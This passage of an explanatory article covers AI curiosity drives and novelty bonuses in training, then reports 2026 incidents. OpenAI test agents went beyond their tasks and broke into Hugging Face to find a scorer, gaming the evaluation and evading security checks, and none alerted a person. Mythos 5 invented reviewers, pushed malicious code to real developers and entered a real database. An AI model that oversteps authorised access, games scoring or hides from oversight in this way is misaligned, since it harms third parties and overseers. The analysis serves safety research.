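which can't exceed the error it started with. A fixed subject therefore provides only a limited amount of reward, however long the AI studies it. Musk could answer that humanity isn't fixed and keeps producing new things to learn. That gives the AI some reason to keep people around, but no reason to treat them well. *maximal curiousity is not useful*, another critique of the plan, suggests that people themselves are more curious about conflict than about harmony, if fiction is any guide.

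Pretraining may make this worse. The training data contain a lot about ordinary human life, so a pretrained model starts with a relatively small $e_0$ for it. The model would have more to learn from people in conditions nobody has recorded, many of which nobody would choose.

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Suppose we reward an AI whenever it seems curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. It may be curious only about things that already exist, and so might forbid people from having children. Or it may value complexity in a technical sense that ranks random noise above human beings, which is a larger version of the noisy-TV problem.

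Giving an AI exactly human curiosity would be as hard as giving it good values directly. According to *maximal curiousity is not useful*, what interests people depends on their values, since most of us care more about gossip than about the number of valence electrons in carbon. To do either, designers would have to reconcile differences between people, turn the result into a training objective and make sure that the AI really adopted it. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to a book about superintelligence, adds that an AI devoted to truth above all would be lethal, because keeping people healthy and free is not an efficient way to discover truths.

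Alexander doubts that AIs' values often flip to their opposites. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard to oppose Nazism, and he had never seen it start praising Hitler. If such flips did happen, a maximally curious AI could presumably flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI as long as it isn't the whole plan for safety. He would rather start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people, but nobody could call off an AI that valued curiosity above obedience. Byrnes's similar suggestion that designers might switch curiosity off also depends on the AI not resisting.

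### Are current agents curious?

Current language-model agents may not have a curiosity drive. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that these agents explore by chance. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Designers can make its choice of words more random, generate several answers and keep the best, or let it look up documents. These methods change how the system samples from the model or what the model reads, but not the model's weights.

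Amayuelas and colleagues draw on older research into artificial curiosity to set out five commitments that a curious agent must meet. They propose a behavioural test for each of the first four. The fifth applies only in open-ended settings, where nobody has specified what to investigate.

| Commitment | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
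| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Check that its errors fall more than those of an agent that did not receive the observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly because they should improve its predictions | Check that it prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, and that the preference disappears without the intrinsic signal |
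| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations leave its context window, the text it can process at once | Check that its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing its stored memory as well |
| Choose what to investigate | Decide for itself what is worth predicting | None |

The difference can be illustrated with an agent that investigates a new material. An agent that explores by chance generates many hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that should teach it the most. It then revises the hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

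Several well-known systems do not meet this standard. Reflexion stores an agent's reflections on its failures, and Voyager builds a library of skills, but neither chooses actions to improve its predictions. The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve search for answers to problems that people have set. Amayuelas and colleagues consider three other systems closer to meeting the standard. WorldLLM chooses actions that test its written hypotheses about an environment. SENSEI, the robot-exploration method intended to make curiosity safer, seeks out states its world model is uncertain about. AutoDiscovery favours experiments that are expected to change a language model's beliefs. None of the three fully decides for itself what to investigate.

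Amayuelas and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that a language model already learns during an episode, because its predictions improve as observations accumulate in its context. They accept that this could satisfy the first two commitments, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions in order to learn, and loses the improvement when the observations leave its context. The second is that agents with tools already interact with their environments. They answer that interaction is necessary for curiosity but not sufficient, and cite research in which agents discovered useful information and failed to act on it. The third is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. They answer that it usually does so between episodes, too late to guide what the agent investigates next.

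These replies work for Amayuelas and colleagues' definition of curiosity, but an agent can have a novelty drive without meeting that definition. An agent with a count-based bonus can seek new states in Montezuma's Revenge without predicting anything about them, so it fails the first commitment. The timing of weight updates also matters less for safety than for the definition. If last month's training taught an agent to seek new states, it may seek them today without learning anything further. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity.

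Their test for acting to learn comes closest to detecting a novelty drive. To detect one, the extra information would have to be useless for the task, because an agent that seeks information only as a means would then be indifferent to it. Even then, an agent might investigate because it expects the information to be useful later. If training has already absorbed the intrinsic signal into the model's weights, researchers also can't easily remove the signal to see what changes.

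### Bonuses for unusual answers

Researchers do already use novelty bonuses in training language models, mainly to keep them from settling too early on one way of answering. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. It earned a reward for correct final answers and a bonus for responses that it had considered improbable. For a response of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), the bonus is based on

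$$B=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gave to token $o_t$ after the question $q$ and the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 90%, $B$ is about 0.11. If it gave every token 50%, $B$ is about 0.69. This is the logarithm of the response's perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a text is to a model.

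Dai and colleagues point out that a model could exploit an unlimited bonus by writing strange answers of poor quality. They therefore cap it in proportion to the ordinary reward $r$:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ scales the surprise, $\kappa$ sets the cap, and $\omega_t$ weights the bonus at training step $t$. For example, with $\omega_t=1$ and $\kappa=2$, a wrong answer that scores −1 can't score above −0.5 no matter how surprising it is. Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus favours the more surprising answers among correct ones, and most strongly discourages those the model was confident about among wrong ones.

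Their comparison of schedules for $\omega_t$ provides some support for Byrnes's idea of switching curiosity off. The average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 48.2% both without the bonus and with a constant bonus. It was 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule, when the bonus faded gradually, and 50.6% when the bonus was strong early on and then ended abruptly. These differences are modest and come from one small model. The scores also don't show whether the model kept a preference for unusual answers after the bonus ended.

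A second bonus uses the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward a partial answer will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, each trained on a different sample of the data, and rewarded the model for writing text on which those outputs differed. With 16 outputs, the average score was 48.6%, compared with 46.5% for the ordinary version of the same training method. The differences shrank as training went on and were larger for unfamiliar problems, so the bonus behaved much like a visit count. Counting directly had not worked because, when they grouped answers by similarity, most fell into the same group or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished new lines of reasoning from old ones.

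Amayuelas and colleagues object that the perplexity bonus measures novelty in the model's own output, and has nothing to do with how the world responds. The same question separates the other methods:

| Method | What the agent is rewarded for or seeks | Where the novelty is |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity bonus | A response that it considered improbable | Outputs |
| Critic disagreement | Text whose eventual reward is uncertain | Outputs |
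| CoVo | Consistent reasoning, with a bonus for improbable responses | Outputs |
| Ye and colleagues' coverage reward | Places, objects and working actions that it discovers | States of the world |
| WorldLLM | Responses from the environment that its hypotheses predicted badly | States of the world |
| SENSEI | Situations that its world model is uncertain about | States of the world |
| AutoDiscovery | Experimental results that change its beliefs | Findings from existing data |

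Dai and colleagues also describe one method that counts responses and another modelled on RND. Both depend on a numerical summary of the model's reasoning, so they too seem to reward new outputs.

On a mathematics problem, an unusual output is harmless because a program only checks the answer. When a model can use tools, some of its outputs are commands, and an unusual output can bring about a new state of the world. A perplexity bonus could then favour commands that the model's prior knowledge makes it avoid. Suppose that each of the ten commands is a single token, and that the model gives an ordinary command a probability of 10% but the fatal one only 0.1%, because everything it has read advises against running it. Before scaling and the cap, the bonus is about 2.3 for the ordinary command and 6.9 for the fatal one. The model would rarely run the fatal command, but when it did, the bonus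 would be large because the model had given that command such a low probability. The cap would keep the bonus from outweighing a penalty for erasing the machine, but only if the training reward included such a penalty.

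## What agents did when they went beyond the systems they were allowed to use

Investigators have published little about how the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were trained, and none has reported finding a novelty bonus in that training. We know more about what the agents did and wrote during the break-ins, which gives some evidence of why they explored and whether their knowledge restrained them.

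### A search for the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For it, two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

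The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified weakness can't be used to get the flag in 30% to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to pass and found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

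Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the weakness. Submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Although OpenAI had set up no such check, the agents spent the next few days trying to get past one. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding clues about how the scorer worked. METR judges that finding these clues mattered more to them than stealing answers.

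The mistake was hard to correct for the same reason as an overestimate of $p$ in the ten-command example. The agent could learn that the flag was enough only by submitting it, which ended the run. Prior knowledge therefore prolonged the search, much as misleading drawings did for players in Dubey and colleagues' game. An agent that had never read the paper might have submitted the flag and stopped.

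### Why they joined

METR had AI models label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack. These agents all joined during the hour with the most new arrivals, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
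| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 44 cases of opportunistic exploration might look like evidence of a novelty drive. But with 97 agents interested in the scorer, at least 41 of those 44 must have had that reason too. (The researchers did not have time to check the labels closely.)

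Some agents weighed information by its usefulness. One had prepared an experiment that would have told the others more about the scorer after the agent submitted its own answer. It estimated that the experiment could help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, so it removed the experiment before submitting. This is close to a value-of-information calculation, whereas a bonus for novelty would have favoured keeping the experiment. Another agent, which had coordinated much of the group's work, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

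Other behaviour is harder to explain as a means to an end. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to come across something interesting. One built a tool for another agent partly for its "intellectual value", in METR's paraphrase. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

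A novelty drive could produce this kind of mapping, but so could an expectation that access and credentials will be useful for almost anything. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to offer such agents new information that could not help them, as in the behavioural test for curiosity that Amayuelas and colleagues propose. Nobody has reported doing this. The available evidence favours the explanation that the agents seek information because it might be useful, with an unusually loose standard for what might be.

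### Explorers that share what they find

Exploration also becomes more dangerous when agents share discoveries. In an invented example, 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a forbidden system. If they work alone, one of them gets in on average. If they share everything, the chance that at least one finds a way is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63,$$

and all 1,000 can then use it, so on average about 630 get in. Sharing hardly changes what the group can discover, but it gives every member the reach of the luckiest or most skilled one.

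In a similar case at Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on a company server. Participation then rose above 90%.

Restraint does not spread as easily among agents. If half the agents in the example refused to look for a way in, the chance that at least one agent finds one would fall only from 63% to 39%. One of the OpenAI agents recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out, but this did not stop the others.

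The group could also learn from experiments that an agent exploring alone would not survive. Early on, one agent volunteered to try something that might permanently crash its own environment. It promised to report back but never did, and within about ten minutes the others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. Such warnings gave the agents some protection against damage to themselves, but did not protect Hugging Face.

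### Knowing that a system is off limits

METR found strong evidence that the agents often knew they were doing something unintended. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the task's scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. No agent alerted a person, and at most six considered it.

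Knowledge sometimes kept the agents from taking a more serious step. One agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it decided that using the key that way was too great an ethical risk. It still kept investigating with stolen credentials. Another agent asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea when one of the others objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating people to gain access.

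These cases fit the optimistic hypothesis that knowledge makes the remaining harm less severe. But they are anecdotes, found mostly by AI models searching the transcripts, and nobody has counted how many harmful steps the agents declined. The transcripts also come only from agents that used the message board. The many thousands that didn't may have solved their tasks, given up, failed to notice the board or chosen not to use it, and each explanation would imply something very different about how well knowledge restrains agents.

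Knowledge also helped the agents get further. They often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks, and some gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions.

### The British test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered similar behaviour later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted simulated hacking exercises with access to the real internet. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions online, some aimed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one run.

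Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44. The difference is large, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and reused.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It invented people to vouch for the code and wrote to the project's real maintainers, one of whom rejected it. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, says the agent apparently mistook the project for part of its exercise. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent had reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

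An agent choosing actions at random would almost certainly not have invented a second reviewer to vouch for its code. Mythos 5 had enough knowledge of how people approve software to attempt it, but it failed to recognise, or disregarded, that the people involved had nothing to do with its task. Nobody has run a random agent with the same access for comparison, and such an agent might have done simpler damage.

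### Testing whether the knowledge mattered

Anthropic (2026) examined another incident involving Mythos 5, this one from its own evaluations. The instructions for a hacking exercise said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new software. The model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, it mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

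To test whether the model could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap between judging someone else's record and acting safely oneself, but here the model's judgement also failed during the task.

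Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added hints that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the software, the share of replays in which the model said the internet was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. In terms of the ten commands, the hints raised the agent's stated estimate $p$, but the agent gave so little weight to the damage that its choice hardly changed.

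A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet had much more effect. The model never continued with its original route for publishing the software, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reminding it which systems were in scope also worked, but not for long. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since, and in 40% after three turns. It never stopped without a reminder. For an agent that explores for hundreds of steps, this is a serious weakness, since a warning it received at the start may have little influence by the time it matters. (The replays began from transcripts in which the model was already pursuing a risky course, so these rates may not apply to an agent starting afresh.)

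Other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission because the company shared a name with the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, the kind of information-seeking that could make an agent safer, but concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it eventually discovered its mistake, but in most replays it carried on attacking.

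### Tests, safeguards and the pursuit of a score

Agents got so far in large part because evaluators had disabled the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic normally use to block dangerous hacking requests. They did this in all these tests to measure what the models could do. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI also had warnings. Its technical report dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May, and an outage they caused to early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

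But missing safeguards don't explain why only some agents tried to go beyond their tasks, even if they explain why nothing stopped the ones that did. The evaluators in Britain disabled the filters and allowed internet access as a matter of policy, yet five of the seven models did nothing that the institute classed as unsanctioned.

Badly designed tests explain the agents' motive better, because an agent with no legitimate way to succeed has to give up or try something else. In some of the British runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. However, AISI says that agents also misbehaved when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

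Anthropic's later simulations also suggest that the test is only part of the explanation. When an exercise could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The remaining explanations are about what the agents were pursuing. AISI thinks its agents were persistently trying to solve the exercise. This also fits Anthropic's incident, where Mythos 5 never stopped pursuing the flag. Persistence probably played a part at Hugging Face too, since OpenAI calls the research model behind about 95% of the agents a "highly-persistent internal model".

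However, many of those agents were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, yet they kept pursuing a passing score. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Reward-seeking therefore fits the Hugging Face case better than persistence on the task itself. An agent that cared only about finding its assigned weakness would have had little reason to study the scorer.

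Seeking its own reward still doesn't explain why an agent would help others by ruining its own chances of success. Several agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail. Most of these had little to lose, because they were almost out of budget or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. But one with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after the others urged it to sacrifice itself. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, and this behavior may have carried over to strangers on a message board. A drive for novelty doesn't explain the sacrifice either, because an agent that ends its own run will see nothing new.

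All of these incidents can be explained without a novelty drive, though a weak one could have contributed without leaving a clear sign. The behaviour may have come from training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause. It found examples of such reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more frequent as training went on.

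Little of that work has been done publicly for the Hugging Face agents. METR and OpenAI agreed that the independent investigation would not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed from the published account some details of how it had trained the research model. Testing the model for curiosity would be more informative, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the attack, and that even its own researchers could no longer use it.
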